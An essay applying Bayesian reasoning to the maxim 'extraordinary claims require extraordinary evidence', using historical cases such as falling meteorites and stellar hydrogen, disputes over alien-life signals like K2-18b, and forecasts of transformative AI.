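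On 26 April 1803 nearly 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy, and the French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. He collected evidence against each ordinary explanation. Local people had owned no such stones before the explosion, so they hadn't mistaken familiar rocks for fallen ones. The local foundries and mines produced nothing similar, and the district had no volcano. The stones also lay within an ellipse about 10 kilometres long, which pointed in the direction the fireball had travelled. After that, almost nobody disputed that stones could fall from the sky.

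### What Pringle hadn't heard

Disbelief had also reduced the supply of evidence. In 1759 John Pringle, later president of the Royal Society of London, argued that if meteors had fallen to earth, there would long ago have been evidence strong enough "to leave no room to doubt". The Royal Society's journal had published an account of a meteor striking the ground in Jamaica some forty years earlier. Westrum, in *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies*, treats Pringle's argument as an example of a common mistake, in which scientists distrust the public's reports of strange events but assume that the public would have told them if any had really happened.

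Better reports of falling stones might have been available if people had been less afraid of ridicule. In July 1755 five shepherds in southern Italy saw a stone fall. Domenico Tata, a scholar in Naples, obtained the stone and a notarised statement, but friends warned him that the learned and, worse, the half-learned would attack him. He published nothing about it for 39 years, until the fall at Siena made it safe to do so. The Berlin chemist Martin Klaproth analysed one of the Siena stones and also withheld his results until 1803 because the subject was so controversial.

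How much Pringle could infer from the lack of good reports depends on how many he should have expected. Suppose stones fell often enough to produce an average of five good reports by his time, each arriving independently. If people passed on every report, the chance that none would reach him is *e*<sup>-5</sup>, or about 1 in 150, so hearing nothing would favour "stones don't fall" by about 150:1. But if fear and indifference stopped 95% of the reports, he should have expected an average of only 0.25. He would then hear nothing 78% of the time, so hearing nothing would favour his view by only 1.3:1.

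Westrum attributes the mistake to a lack of reports rather than to arrogance. Pringle's presumption works well for ordinary events, which people report freely, but it fails for strange ones because scientists' disbelief discourages the reports that might change their minds. The same loop held back cold fusion, except that here the missing evidence already existed in people's cabinets.

A lack of theory also slowed acceptance. Westrum thinks most scholars saw no possible explanation until Laplace and Biot suggested that volcanoes on the moon had thrown the stones out. Chladni had already explained the stones correctly, but scholars found the mistaken lunar theory easier to accept.

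### Jefferson's letter

Early on 14 December 1807, stones fell around Weston, Connecticut. Yale professors Benjamin Silliman and James Kingsley interviewed witnesses and collected fragments. The following February, Daniel Salmon wrote to President Thomas Jefferson about a 37-pound stone, hoping to show it to the government.

Jefferson's reply is one of the best statements of the maxim. *Who is the liar now?*, from the museum at Monticello, his former home, quotes the main passage. "We certainly are not to deny whatever we cannot account for," he wrote, but facts that don't resemble the known laws of nature need "proofs proportioned to their difficulty". He then listed what a cautious person should weigh: how far the event conflicts with everything observed so far, how strong the testimony is, and how easily our senses mislead us. These are nearly the same as the inputs to Bayes's rule. Astronomy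 Now (1999) quotes an earlier line in which he said that the stone's descent was so hard to explain "as to require careful examination". He recommended a scientific society in Philadelphia to examine it.

So Jefferson used the maxim to ask for an investigation, as Sagan did in his longer version. But his prior odds were out of date, because by 1808 a claim of another fall was no longer extraordinary. Biot had reported on L'Aigle nearly five years earlier, and Jefferson had read a French book on fallen stones by 1805.

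Most people know a different story, in which Jefferson said he would sooner believe that two Yankee professors had lied than that stones had fallen from heaven. The Geophysical Institute's *Early UFO Skeptics* repeats it as fact. Monticello traces it to a speech that Silliman's son gave in 1874, 66 years after the letter, in which he said only that Jefferson "is reported to have said" it. Earlier, in an 1826 eulogy, the politician Samuel Mitchill claimed that Jefferson had dismissed the Weston news with "It is all a lie", but Mitchill hadn't been present when Jefferson supposedly said this.

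### Hydrogen in the stars

Cecilia Payne, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out in 1925 what stars are made of. Each element absorbs light at its own wavelengths and leaves dark lines in a star's spectrum. But a strong line doesn't necessarily mean that an element is common, because only atoms in the right state absorb that light. The Indian physicist Meghnad Saha had shown how the share of atoms in each state depends on temperature and pressure. His theory was "hardly four years old, and still far from general acceptance" when Payne used it, DeVorkin writes in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2010).

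Hydrogen gave a startling result. To absorb visible light, a hydrogen atom must already have an extra 10.2 electronvolts of energy, about 20 times the typical thermal energy at the sun's surface. The share of atoms in that state is roughly

$$4e^{-20.4} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-9}$$

or 1 in 180 million. (The 4 appears because an atom can be in the higher state in four times as many ways as in the lowest.) The sun's hydrogen lines are nevertheless easy to see. So either the sun contains an enormous amount of hydrogen, or the theory was badly wrong about hydrogen. Payne's figures made hydrogen about a million times as common as the metals.

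Henry Norris Russell of Princeton, the leading American expert on stellar spectra, told Payne in January 1925 that her hydrogen figure was "clearly impossible". Astronomers then believed that the sun had much the same composition as the earth, and her results for most other elements agreed with that belief. She printed the hydrogen figure in her thesis but wrote that such an abundance was "almost certainly not real".

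Neither of them quoted the maxim. DeVorkin supplied it as a title, and Deming complains that the title has no apparent relation to the article. The relation seems clear enough, since Russell wanted more evidence than a single new theory could provide before he gave up an established belief. His alternative explanation was that hydrogen atoms in stars behave abnormally. If so, methods that relied less on Saha's theory should have found less hydrogen. Instead, Albrecht Unsöld in 1928 and William McCrea in 1929 found a great deal of it by other methods. Russell then surveyed the sun's atmosphere himself and in 1929 published a figure of 60 parts of hydrogen by volume to 1 part of metal vapour. He accepted the result and cited Payne's work.

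Russell was right to doubt a result that depended on a single new theory, and four years is not long to wait for confirmation. But "clearly impossible" was much too strong, and it came from a man whose opinion could decide a student's career. Payne's numbers stayed in print, so other astronomers could use them, but she had disowned the conclusion, and many people later credited it to Russell. He was right to reject the figure of a million, though. Modern measurements give about 30,000 hydrogen atoms in the sun for every iron atom, far fewer but still enough to make hydrogen the main ingredient.

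### An impact 12,900 years ago

In 2007 Richard Firestone and 25 colleagues proposed that an object from space had struck or exploded over North America 12,900 years ago. They thought it had set off a cold period called the Younger Dryas and helped kill off the mammoths. Their evidence was a thin layer of sediment at sites across the continent. It contained tiny spheres of glass and carbon, charred material and extra iridium, a metal rare in the earth's crust but more common in meteorites.

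Nicholas Pinter and Scott Ishman, the geologists who warned that "spectacular stories" use up scientific credibility, also disputed the evidence, saying that the supposed traces of an impact came from the dust of tiny meteorites, which constantly settles on the earth. When other scientists objected, Pinter and Ishman (2008), in *Impacts, mega-tsunami, and other extraordinary claims*, wrote that they had hoped for such a discussion. They also used weather records to dispute a separate claim that giant waves from more recent ocean impacts had left V-shaped deposits on coasts.

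Bunch, Kennett and Kennett (2008), in a reply also titled *Impacts, mega-tsunami, and other extraordinary claims*, called the dust explanation "unsupportable". They cited an estimate that 2.5 billion grams of material from space reach the earth each year. Spread evenly, that is about 5 millionths of a gram per square metre a year, or half a milligram in a century. A layer with much more than this needs another explanation, unless wind or water concentrated the dust. Geologists can measure these quantities, so either side could have lost this argument, but no measurement could have answered the warning about credibility.

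The dispute has gone on ever since:

| Evidence for an impact | Evidence or argument against it |
|---|---|
| A 2012 study found the tiny spheres at sites where an earlier team had missed them | The earlier team, in 2009, had found no peak at the right level, and critics say such spheres also occur in layers of other ages |
| A 2015 analysis of 23 sites found that their layers could all date from the same century | A 2014 review found that only 3 of 29 sites had a layer securely dated to the right time |
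| A 2013 study found a spike of platinum in Greenland ice from about the right time | A 2025 study placed the spike decades after the cooling began and preferred a volcanic source |
| In 2025 supporters reported quartz grains with signs of shock at three sites | Nobody has found a crater of the right age |

Deming treats Pinter and Ishman's article as a misuse of the maxim, because the impact hypothesis had "significant corroborating evidence". But he cites a 2007 news report for that evidence, and by 2016, when he wrote, several items on the original list had held up poorly, including the iridium. In 2023 Vance Holliday and colleagues published a long review that they described as a comprehensive refutation, which the hypothesis's supporters reject. The platinum and the spheres still need explaining, but it looks less likely than it did in 2007 that an impact caused the cooling. The maxim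 didn't stop the research, since both sides have been publishing for nearly twenty years.

### DNA from fathers

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have a little DNA of their own. People normally inherit it only from their mothers, so genealogists and forensic scientists use it to trace maternal lines. In 2018 Shiyu Luo, Taosheng Huang and colleagues described three families in which 17 people had a mixture of two types of mitochondrial DNA, apparently one from each parent. The less common type often made up a large share of the mixture, and in some people the two types were present in nearly equal amounts.

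Antonio Salas and colleagues put the maxim in the title of their reply. They complained that the report they were answering didn't describe how the researchers had handled the samples, that independent laboratories hadn't adequately confirmed the findings, and that the findings conflicted with a large body of earlier data. More work could resolve all three complaints.

Luo and colleagues had themselves noticed that the ability to inherit the father's type seemed to run in families like a dominant gene on an ordinary chromosome, which was a clue to another explanation. Pieces of mitochondrial DNA sometimes get copied into the chromosomes in a cell's nucleus, and a father can pass those on like any other gene. Luo's group thought that nuclear copies were unlikely to explain such large shares. If a blood cell contains 150 copies of its real mitochondrial DNA, one copy in the nucleus would make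 up less than 1% of the total, but 100 copies joined end to end in a chromosome would make up 40%.

Two later studies found such strings of copies. In 2020 Wei Wei, Patrick Chinnery and colleagues searched the genomes of 11,035 sets of parents and children. They found seven children who seemed to have mitochondrial DNA from both parents, and in all seven cases the father had probably passed on a long string of copies in his nuclear DNA. If none of the 11,035 children inherited their father's mitochondria, the rate of such inheritance is probably below about 1 in 3,700.

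In 2021 Sabine Lutz-Bonengel and colleagues tested the idea more directly in another family with mixed types. Hair shafts and platelets, which lack the usual nuclear DNA, contained only one type. When the researchers removed the mitochondrial DNA from skin cells, only the other type remained, so it must have been in the nucleus.

These studies looked at other families, so applying their explanation to Luo's three is still an inference, though a strong one. In terms of Truzzi's distinction between events and explanations, the mixtures were probably real events that the researchers had misinterpreted. A critic who had insisted that the samples were contaminated would have been right to reject paternal inheritance, but for the wrong reason.

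### A small dark tapir

In 2013 Mario Cozzuol and colleagues described a new species of tapir, *Tapirus kabomani*. They relied on skulls, mitochondrial DNA and the knowledge of local hunters, who distinguished a small, dark kind of tapir from the common lowland one.

In 2014 Robert Voss, Kristofer Helgen and Sharon Jansa published an objection whose title began with the maxim. Deming quotes them as calling it "a fundamental principle of scientific skepticism". They argued that neither the DNA nor the skulls clearly separated these animals from lowland tapirs, and that hunters' names for animals are weak evidence about species. Cozzuol and colleagues replied by asking how much evidence a new species should need.

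That was a fair question, because it isn't obvious that the claim was extraordinary. Zoologists describe new mammals every year, but most are small, such as bats and rodents, and nobody had described a new living tapir since the nineteenth century. The claim therefore seems much less likely when compared with discoveries of large mammals than with discoveries of mammals in general. Biologists also disagree about how distinct a population has to be to count as a species, and more evidence can't settle that disagreement because it is about a definition.

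Later genetic work, published in 2016, placed the new tapir within the variation of the lowland species, and most specialists now treat it as the same animal. So Voss and colleagues were probably right. The hunters may well have seen small, dark tapirs, so they weren't necessarily mistaken in the way that Berthelon thought the people of Barbotan were. But unlike a falling stone, a separate species can't be recognized just by looking at an animal in the forest.

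### Telling an argument from a dismissal

In each of the five disputes, at least some of the objectors had an explanation of their own, and it predicted something that others could check:

| Claim | Objectors' explanation | What it predicted | What people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Falling stones** | Lightning struck rocks on the ground | Stones match the local rocks | They match each other instead |
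| **Hydrogen in stars** | Hydrogen atoms behave abnormally | Other methods find less hydrogen | They find plenty |
| **Younger Dryas impact** | Dust from space settles steadily | Similar material in other layers | Still disputed |
| **DNA from fathers** | An error, or copies in the nucleus | The second type is absent from cells without a nucleus | It is absent |
| **New tapir** | Variation within one species | More DNA blurs the boundary | It does |

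The objectors were wrong in the first two cases, but their explanations still helped because they showed other people where to look. Berthelon's remark about Barbotan gave nobody anything to look for. Neither did the remark of the physicist who, according to Westrum, said he wouldn't believe in falling stones even if one landed at his feet.

A good way to judge an objection is to ask whether much better evidence would force it to change. Salas and colleagues would have had to drop their complaint about independent laboratories if three more had confirmed the result. The objection that something is "physically impossible" would stand whatever anybody found, and so would the warning that a story is too spectacular to consider. Pinter and Ishman's articles contain both kinds of objection, so a reader has to judge each argument rather than the authors as a whole.

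It is also a bad sign when critics stop discussing the claim and start discussing the people who made it. Westrum borrows an example from Sigmund Freud. If somebody says that the centre of the earth is full of carbonic acid, we may think it unlikely but would listen to a proposal for testing it. If somebody says that it is full of jam, we ask what sort of person would think so. Critics often responded to witnesses of falling stones in the second way. Asking how a witness might have gone wrong is legitimate, since the answer affects the likelihood ratio, but it becomes a dismissal when the critic asks nothing else.

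We learn much less from a critic's politeness. In June 1802 the naturalist Eugène Patrin attacked Howard's work in seventeen pages of sarcasm, calling "the love of the marvelous" the most dangerous enemy of science. Howard's colleague, the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon, answered angrily that Patrin had never seen one of the stones. He asked how lightning could have put nickel into them, and said it couldn't be chance that the same rare type was found wherever people reported a fall. In December Patrin conceded everything. His reasons weren't all good, since he had decided that stones forming in the air would support his own theory of volcanoes, but he had read the evidence and changed his mind. The Swiss naturalist Guillaume DeLuc also knew the reports thoroughly, but for years he found a reason to reject every one.

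### Why vindications mislead

People with unpopular theories often cite the meteorite case. Westrum noted in 1978 that advocates of UFOs and sea serpents used it to argue that scientists resist anything new, while critics replied that the evidence for meteorites had been far better. He thought the cases were similar enough to be worth comparing, but left open how far the lesson applied elsewhere.

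A story about a vindicated outsider shows that scientists can wrongly reject a true claim. It can't show how often they do, because hardly anyone remembers the false claims that they rightly rejected. Suppose that scientists reject 1,000 strange claims, of which 10 are true. Eight of the true ones eventually win acceptance and become famous, while 10 of the 990 false ones become famous as blunders or frauds:

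| | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All rejected claims** | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| **Famous rejected claims** | 8 | 10 | 44% |

Someone who knew only the famous cases would think a rejected claim had almost an even chance of being true, and someone who had read only books about misunderstood geniuses would think it was almost certainly true.

The story of scholars wrongly dismissing meteorites leaves out the other reports they dismissed. Marvin notes that people had also reported rains of blood, milk, wool and flesh, and that scholars rejected these along with the stones. They also rejected the fossils and axe heads that supposedly came down with lightning. Someone who disbelieved every report of odd things falling from the sky would have been right about most kinds of object and wrong about one. The French physician Joséf Izarn's 1803 list of 34 reported falls was mostly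 stones, but it also included mercury, sulphur and sticky matter.

The famous cases also leave out the most damaging rejections of true claims, because if disbelief stops all research on a claim, nobody finds out that it was true. Tata's stone was almost such a case. It crumbled in a public library in Naples, and somebody threw it out or lost it before he published anything. We know about it only because other stones fell near Siena while he was still alive.

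The five disputes here can't supply the missing rate either. Two are well known because the outsiders won, and the other three are easy to find because critics used the language of the maxim in a title. To measure how often the maxim misleads people, somebody would have to list strange claims when they first appear, before anyone knows which are true, and follow all of them for decades. They would also have to count untested claims as unknown rather than as correct rejections.

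## How is the saying applied to claims of alien life?

Nobody knows how common alien life is, whereas geologists who argue about an ancient impact know roughly how often large objects hit the earth. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, points out that we know of only one inhabited planet. Earth is also a poor guide, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where life arose. The prior odds of alien life could therefore be almost anything. In 1982 Carl Sagan and 72 other scientists, some of whom expected the search for alien signals to fail, signed a petition saying that no argument made in advance could replace looking.

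The likelihood ratio is also hard to estimate, because it depends on everything else that could have caused the evidence. Some of those causes may be *unconceived alternatives*, explanations that nobody has thought of yet. In 2020 researchers proposed the gas phosphine as a sign of life on rocky planets, because they knew of no way for such planets to make it without life. Astronomers then reported phosphine on Venus. By 2024 other researchers had described at least three ways of making it without life (Kipping, 2026, *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*).

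### Eliminating every known cause

In *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, Kipping and Wright (2023) explain why people who look for aliens argue by elimination. Sufficiently advanced aliens could cause anything we observe, and they could hide from any search. Finding something that aliens *could* have done is therefore no evidence for them. Searchers instead look for something that no known ordinary cause can explain, where "ordinary" covers everything except aliens, from unusual chemistry to spy satellites.

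Suppose astronomers find such a signal. Let *q* be the probability, given the data, that no known ordinary cause produced it. Let *u* be the probability that an unknown ordinary cause is responsible, if no known one is. Then:

1. The signal comes from aliens if no known cause produced it and no unknown one did either. The probability of this is *q*(1 − *u*).
2. Otherwise, either a known cause produced it, with probability 1 − *q*, or an unknown one did, with probability *qu*.
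3. The odds in favour of aliens are therefore

$$\frac{q(1-u)}{(1-q)+qu}$$

4. In the best possible case, astronomers have ruled out every known cause, so *q* is 1 and the odds are (1 − *u*)/*u*.
5. For these odds to be above 10:1, *u* must be below 1/11, or 9.09%.

Real cases are harder than this because known causes can never be ruled out completely. If there is a 5% chance that a known cause produced the signal, *u* must be below 4.3%. If the chance is 10%, the odds can't exceed 9:1 even if unknown causes are impossible.

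Anyone who argues for aliens by elimination therefore also claims that our list of ordinary causes is nearly complete. A better telescope can raise *q*, but a sharper view of the same signal doesn't change *u*. Kipping and Wright describe a perfect observer who sees an object in the sky and can't identify it. The object certainly exists, but that is little evidence of aliens, since nobody can know about every balloon, drone and satellite.

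The prior odds of alien life still affect this calculation through *u*. Suppose unknown chemistry produces a certain gas on 100 planets in every million, and life produces it on 500. Then *u* is 100/600, or about 17%, and the odds for life are only 5:1. Life would have to produce the gas on more than 1,000 planets in every million to pass 10:1.

Kipping and Wright assume that the data can't distinguish aliens from an unknown ordinary cause. This is reasonable for a gas or a strange light. Researchers have found several ways for lifeless planets to build up oxygen, which once looked like a good sign of life. Oxygen together with methane would be a better sign, although a telescope might be combining the light of a lifeless planet with that of a methane-rich moon. The assumption fails for a radio transmission carrying a long, detailed message. Kipping and Wright think *u* might already be small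 enough in that case, because it is so hard to imagine anything except technology producing such a message.

### How many planets would be enough?

One might hope to avoid the problem by finding the same gas on many planets. Kipping tested this with an imaginary telescope that never makes a mistake. He assumed no knowledge of how many planets have life or of how many produce the gas without it, treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely in both cases. If all *N* planets in a survey have the gas, the likelihood ratio in favour of life is then

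$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

This sum grows very slowly as more planets are surveyed. A survey of 25 planets, about the number planned for NASA's proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory, would give a ratio of at most 3.9:1. Reaching 10:1 would take 12,366 planets, all with the gas. So many are needed because a chemical process that works on nearly all planets would explain the results almost as well as life.

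The result depends on taking that process seriously. If chemists could show that no more than 90% of lifeless planets produce the gas, 14 planets would be enough. Kipping replies that such limits are hard to justify and that small changes in them greatly affect the number of planets needed: a limit of 99.9% requires 461, and one of 99.99% requires 2,165. But a limit of 90% seems modest for a gas that is difficult to make without life, and chemists can gather evidence for it.

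Kipping's solution is to look for a gas that might indicate life in two groups of planets, one more likely to have life than the other. If astronomers survey 12 planets in each group and find the gas much more often in one, ordinary chemistry that affects both groups equally can't explain the difference. Of the 169 possible pairs of results, 40 would give strong evidence for life. It is hard to find two groups that differ in how often they have life but not in their chemistry. For example, planets too hot for life also have different chemistry because of the heat.

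### Visitors from other stars

Avi Loeb, an astrophysicist at Harvard, is the best-known scientist to dispute the maxim in this field. In October 2017 astronomers discovered 'Oumuamua, the first object from another star system seen passing through ours. Its brightness changed so much as it tumbled that it had to be very elongated or very flat. It also sped up slightly in a way that gravity didn't explain, although nobody saw the gas or dust that pushes comets along. In 2018 Shmuel Bialy and Loeb calculated that sunlight could have pushed it if it was less than a millimetre thick, and suggested that it might be a piece of alien technology. In his 2021 book *Extraterrestrial*, Loeb argued that technology was the simplest explanation.

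Loeb objects to the maxim partly because he thinks alien technology shouldn't count as extraordinary, since planets like ours are common and we have launched interstellar probes ourselves. He also complains that scientists demand extraordinary evidence but decline to fund the search for it, even though physicists have spent large sums looking for hypothetical particles that nobody has detected.

Wright has some sympathy with this. He describes Loeb as wanting "very flat priors", meaning that natural and artificial explanations should start with fairly similar probabilities. But people tend to confuse the claim that scientists' prior for alien technology is too low with the claim that a particular piece of evidence brings its probability close to one, and Wright advises keeping the two separate. His own example is the idea that another technological species lived on Earth long before us. He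 used to put its probability very near zero because he assumed that such a species would have left obvious traces. After reading a paper showing that the traces might not have lasted, he raised his estimate, but he still thinks the idea is unlikely.

Loeb's complaint about funding depends only on the claim about priors, and it is a fair argument for building better instruments. The argument in his book depends on the claim about 'Oumuamua itself, which is much harder to defend. In 2019 Michele Bannister and colleagues reviewed the observations and concluded that they were consistent with a natural object. Others have since proposed that it was a lump of frozen hydrogen, a chip of nitrogen ice from a Pluto-like world, or a small comet releasing hydrogen trapped in its ice. Loeb has published objections to all three, but even if all his objections are right, they only raise *q*. 'Oumuamua was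 the first object of its kind ever seen, so astronomers had little reason to think their list of natural explanations was complete.

The second interstellar object, found in 2019, was plainly a comet. The third, 3I/ATLAS, was discovered in July 2025. Loeb and two colleagues soon published a paper asking whether it was alien technology, though they said it was by far most likely a natural object. They were claiming that the possibility deserved checking, and Wright's advice supports making such a claim. Loeb then publicised a growing list of anomalies. One was that the object's path lay within 5° of the plane of the earth's orbit. Only about one random path in 500 would lie that close to the plane and run in the opposite direction to the earth's motion, as this one did.

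If aliens were certain to choose such a path, the likelihood ratio would favour aliens by 500 to 1. But nobody had predicted that they would, and if the object had arrived from directly above the solar system, somebody could have found that suspicious too. This is another example of the look-elsewhere effect. Telescopes showed 3I/ATLAS releasing dust, water and carbon dioxide, as a comet should, and in November 2025 NASA said it was a comet.

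### A thousand strange sightings

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, came to a similar conclusion about UFOs and called it "awkward". David Thorstad quotes his argument at length in *Epistemics*. Hanson estimates that people have reported over 100,000 UFOs since 1940. About 5% of the reports are hard to explain, because there were many witnesses, reliable witnesses or physical evidence. In at least a thousand, the object also appeared to do things that no known aircraft can do. He considers four explanations:

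- The witnesses made mistakes or hallucinated.
- Somebody lied or staged a hoax.
- A secret group on earth has amazing devices.
- A secret group from elsewhere has them.

Hanson thinks mistakes can explain only a modest fraction of the thousand, since most would have to be "closer to gross incompetence than to 'oops'". Scattered hoaxers couldn't account for the rest, and a conspiracy would have had to operate for decades in many countries, including the Soviet Union. He therefore gives substantial weight to the last two explanations.

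Thorstad replies that Hanson gives no argument for dismissing the usual explanation, which is that people made mistakes. He asks why the same reasoning wouldn't establish that ghosts, witches and Bigfoot exist. Hanson says he has looked at the best evidence for angels, ghosts and fairies and it seems much worse, but he doesn't show this.

The likelihood ratio again depends on how many such reports there would be without aliens. If ordinary mistakes produce a report this impressive 1% of the time, they explain all 1,000 of the impressive reports among the 100,000. If the rate is only 0.5%, we would expect 500, and chance would essentially never produce the other 500. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on knowing this rate to within a factor of two, and he never estimates it.

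He may also be judging the mistakes unfairly. It is not surprising for one person in a hundred to make a gross error, and the thousand reports were selected as the most impressive of 100,000, so we should expect them to include the worst errors. The Campeche lights, for example, were oil flares, even though a trained military crew reported them and had an infrared recording.

Thorstad's comparison with ghosts is the best part of his reply, because it suggests a way to estimate the missing rate. If people produce equally impressive reports of things that don't exist, then impressive reports are weak evidence. But he goes too far in saying that Hanson has no credible evidence, since a thousand puzzling reports are at least a reason to ask how often people make such mistakes. Kipping and Wright explain that this is hard to measure directly because a researcher would have to watch witnesses in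 a place known to be free of alien craft, and no place could be known to be free of them if they could be anywhere.

### A gas on K2-18b

K2-18b is a planet about 124 light years away, with 2.6 times Earth's radius and nearly nine times its mass. It gets about as much light from its star as Earth gets from the sun. Nikku Madhusudhan, an astronomer at Cambridge, and his colleagues think it may be a "hycean" world, with an ocean under an atmosphere of hydrogen. When the planet crosses in front of its star, some starlight passes through its atmosphere, and each gas absorbs particular wavelengths.

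In 2023 Madhusudhan's group used the James Webb Space Telescope to find methane at about 5σ and carbon dioxide at about 3σ in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18 b. They also saw a hint of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), which on Earth comes almost entirely from living things, mainly marine algae. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) explains that the hint was weak because methane absorbs at nearly the same near-infrared wavelengths. In April 2025 the group reported a new observation at longer wavelengths, where DMS is easier to distinguish. They found evidence at about 3σ for DMS or the related gas dimethyl disulfide, or both.

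That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20:1. But the ratio compares an atmosphere containing these gases with one that lacks them, so it doesn't directly measure the evidence for life. The signal comes from life only if the absorption is real, DMS or its relative causes it, and living things made the gas. For illustration, suppose the first condition has a probability of 60%, the second 20% if the first is true, and the third 30% if both are. The probability that life produced the signal is then 3.6%.

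Other astronomers questioned every step:

- **Is the absorption real?** Kevin Stevenson and colleagues argued in 2025 that unknown instrument errors could have produced it. Jake Taylor found that a flat line, with no absorption by any gas, described the data adequately.
- **Is it DMS?** Rafael Luque and colleagues analysed all the Webb data together and found the evidence insufficient, partly because ethane could look much the same. Luis Welbanks and colleagues showed that other molecules fit too. *The Atmospheric Composition of Sub-Neptune K2-18 b and Implications for its Formation* (2025) describes an earlier reanalysis of the near-infrared data, which confirmed the methane but raised doubts about DMS and carbon dioxide. Newer observations have since supported the carbon dioxide.
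- **Did life make it?** In 2024 Nathan Reed and colleagues made DMS in a laboratory by shining ultraviolet light on a mixture of simple gases. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) also notes a dispute over whether the planet could have formed with enough water for an ocean.

In September 2026 Madhusudhan and three colleagues replied with a survey of ten planets. Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, tried more than 150 molecules on the longer-wavelength data. These are the likelihood ratios for some of the molecules that did well on K2-18b, each compared with an atmosphere without that molecule. The two columns come from two ways of processing the same observation:

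| Molecule | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| **Chloroethane** | 25:1 | 81:1 |
| **Methacrylonitrile** | 13:1 | 18:1 |
| **Butane** | 13:1 | 13:1 |
| **Propyne** | 12:1 | 16:1 |
| **DMS** | 9:1 | 16:1 |

Dividing one ratio by the other shows that the data favour chloroethane over DMS by between three and five to one. Anyone who prefers DMS has to argue that it was the more likely molecule before the data were considered. When Binet and colleagues used three further versions of the data, from Luque's group, the ratio for DMS rose as high as 270:1, but other molecules had even higher ratios. Because data processing changed the ratio thirtyfold, there is good reason not to take any single ratio literally.

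Binet and colleagues have a better argument that the absorption is real. K2-18b and two other fairly cool planets of similar size have similar spectra, and all three show hints of complex molecules. The other seven planets, which are too hot or too large for life, do not. A faulty instrument should have affected all ten. This argument resembles Kipping's comparison of two groups and has the weakness he warned about, since cool planets also have different chemistry. It therefore supports the claim that something in the atmosphere is absorbing light, but not that life put it there. The best-fitting molecules also differ among the three cool planets.

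They also point out that astronomers have reported gases and clouds on hot giant planets, such as sulfur dioxide on WASP-39b, from evidence no stronger than this. The maxim justifies the double standard in that case, because observations at other wavelengths had also found sulfur dioxide on the planet, which made its prior odds much higher. The complaint is more persuasive for claims without such support, like the silicate clouds on WASP-17b, which appeared with one method of processing the data but not another.

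As of late 2026, methane is well established in K2-18b's atmosphere, carbon dioxide is probably present, and DMS is unconfirmed. More observations at the longer wavelengths would help most, but astronomers have none planned for this planet.

### Seven levels instead of one threshold

Headlines about K2-18b asked whether scientists had found life, as though one result could settle it. In 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed reporting such results on a scale of seven levels, called the Confidence of Life Detection scale. The table follows the version in *Life on the Edge* (2025), with the state of the K2-18b claim added:

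| Level | What researchers need to show | DMS on K2-18b |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A signal that life is known to produce | Disputed |
| **2** | It isn't contamination | Instrument error still possible |
| **3** | Life could produce it in that environment | Possible in models of an ocean planet with about 20 times the earth's biological activity |
| **4** | All known non-living sources are implausible there | Not shown |
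| **5** | A second, independent signal of life | None |
| **6** | Later observations rule out alternatives proposed since the announcement | None |
| **7** | Follow-up observations find behaviour predicted for life there | None |

Researchers can use the scale to announce a level 1 result without anyone deciding whether it is "extraordinary evidence", and readers can see which test should come next. Researchers still need prior odds, though. *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) notes that researchers currently start by assuming that life is not the explanation, and recommends stating this openly.

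Levels 4 and 6 deal with different parts of the problem that Kipping and Wright described. At level 4, researchers rule out the causes they know about. At level 6, others have time to think of new ones, as chemists did with phosphine. Like a clean audit of an experiment, a long search that finds no other explanation should lower *u*, though nobody can say exactly how far.

*Life on the Edge* calls level 7 "the cherry on the cake rather than the foundation of our belief", which seems to undervalue it. Level 7 is the only level that requires a successful prediction about how life would behave. If astronomers predicted a pattern that living things should produce and then found it, an unknown chemical process could match the prediction only by luck or by behaving as life does. Such a result would help to distinguish life from causes nobody has thought of, which ruling out known causes can't do.

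## How is the saying applied to forecasts about AI and to machine consciousness?

People who disagree about what AI will do in the next century argue mostly about prior odds, because nobody can observe the future in advance the way astronomers can observe K2-18b again. Critics say that predictions of AI transforming or ending human civilisation are extraordinary claims with thin evidence. Some forecasters reply that these predictions are less extraordinary than they sound.

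Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gave that reply in detail. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. By "transformative AI" he mainly meant systems that could do essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. He put the probability of such systems arriving at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

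Karnofsky expected readers to find the idea of transformative AI too wild to accept without very good arguments, which had been his own first reaction. He thinks people who react this way usually have a simple comparison in mind. For example, if somebody says their start-up will be the next Google, we think of all the start-ups that weren't. So he looked for the comparisons that make transformative AI seem unlikely and asked what prior odds each one implies.

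### Sixty-five years of trying

One comparison is with the past of AI itself. Researchers have tried for decades to build such machines and failed, so why expect them to succeed now? Laplace's rule gives a rough answer. If an effort has failed in each of *n* years so far, the probability that it will succeed within the next *m* years is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Researchers usually date the start of AI to 1956, so there had been 65 years of failure by 2021. The rule then gives a 15/81, or 19%, probability of success by 2036. After 10,000 years of failure, it would give only 0.15% over the next 15 years. A few decades of failure are therefore weak evidence that success is far off.

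An Open Philanthropy study used more careful versions of this rule and got lower figures. It considered only how long people had been trying, how much effort they had put in and the fact that they hadn't succeeded. The table shows how strong the remaining evidence about AI would have to be to justify Karnofsky's forecasts:

| By | Study's best guess | Karnofsky's forecast | Likelihood ratio needed |
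|---|---|---|---|
| **2036** | 8% | Over 10% | 1.3:1 |
| **2060** | 13% | About 50% | 7:1 |
| **2100** | 20% | About 67% | 8:1 |

Even if he started from the study's lowest figures (1%, 3% and 5%), he would need ratios of only about 11:1, 32:1 and 38:1, so by this comparison his forecasts are hardly extraordinary.

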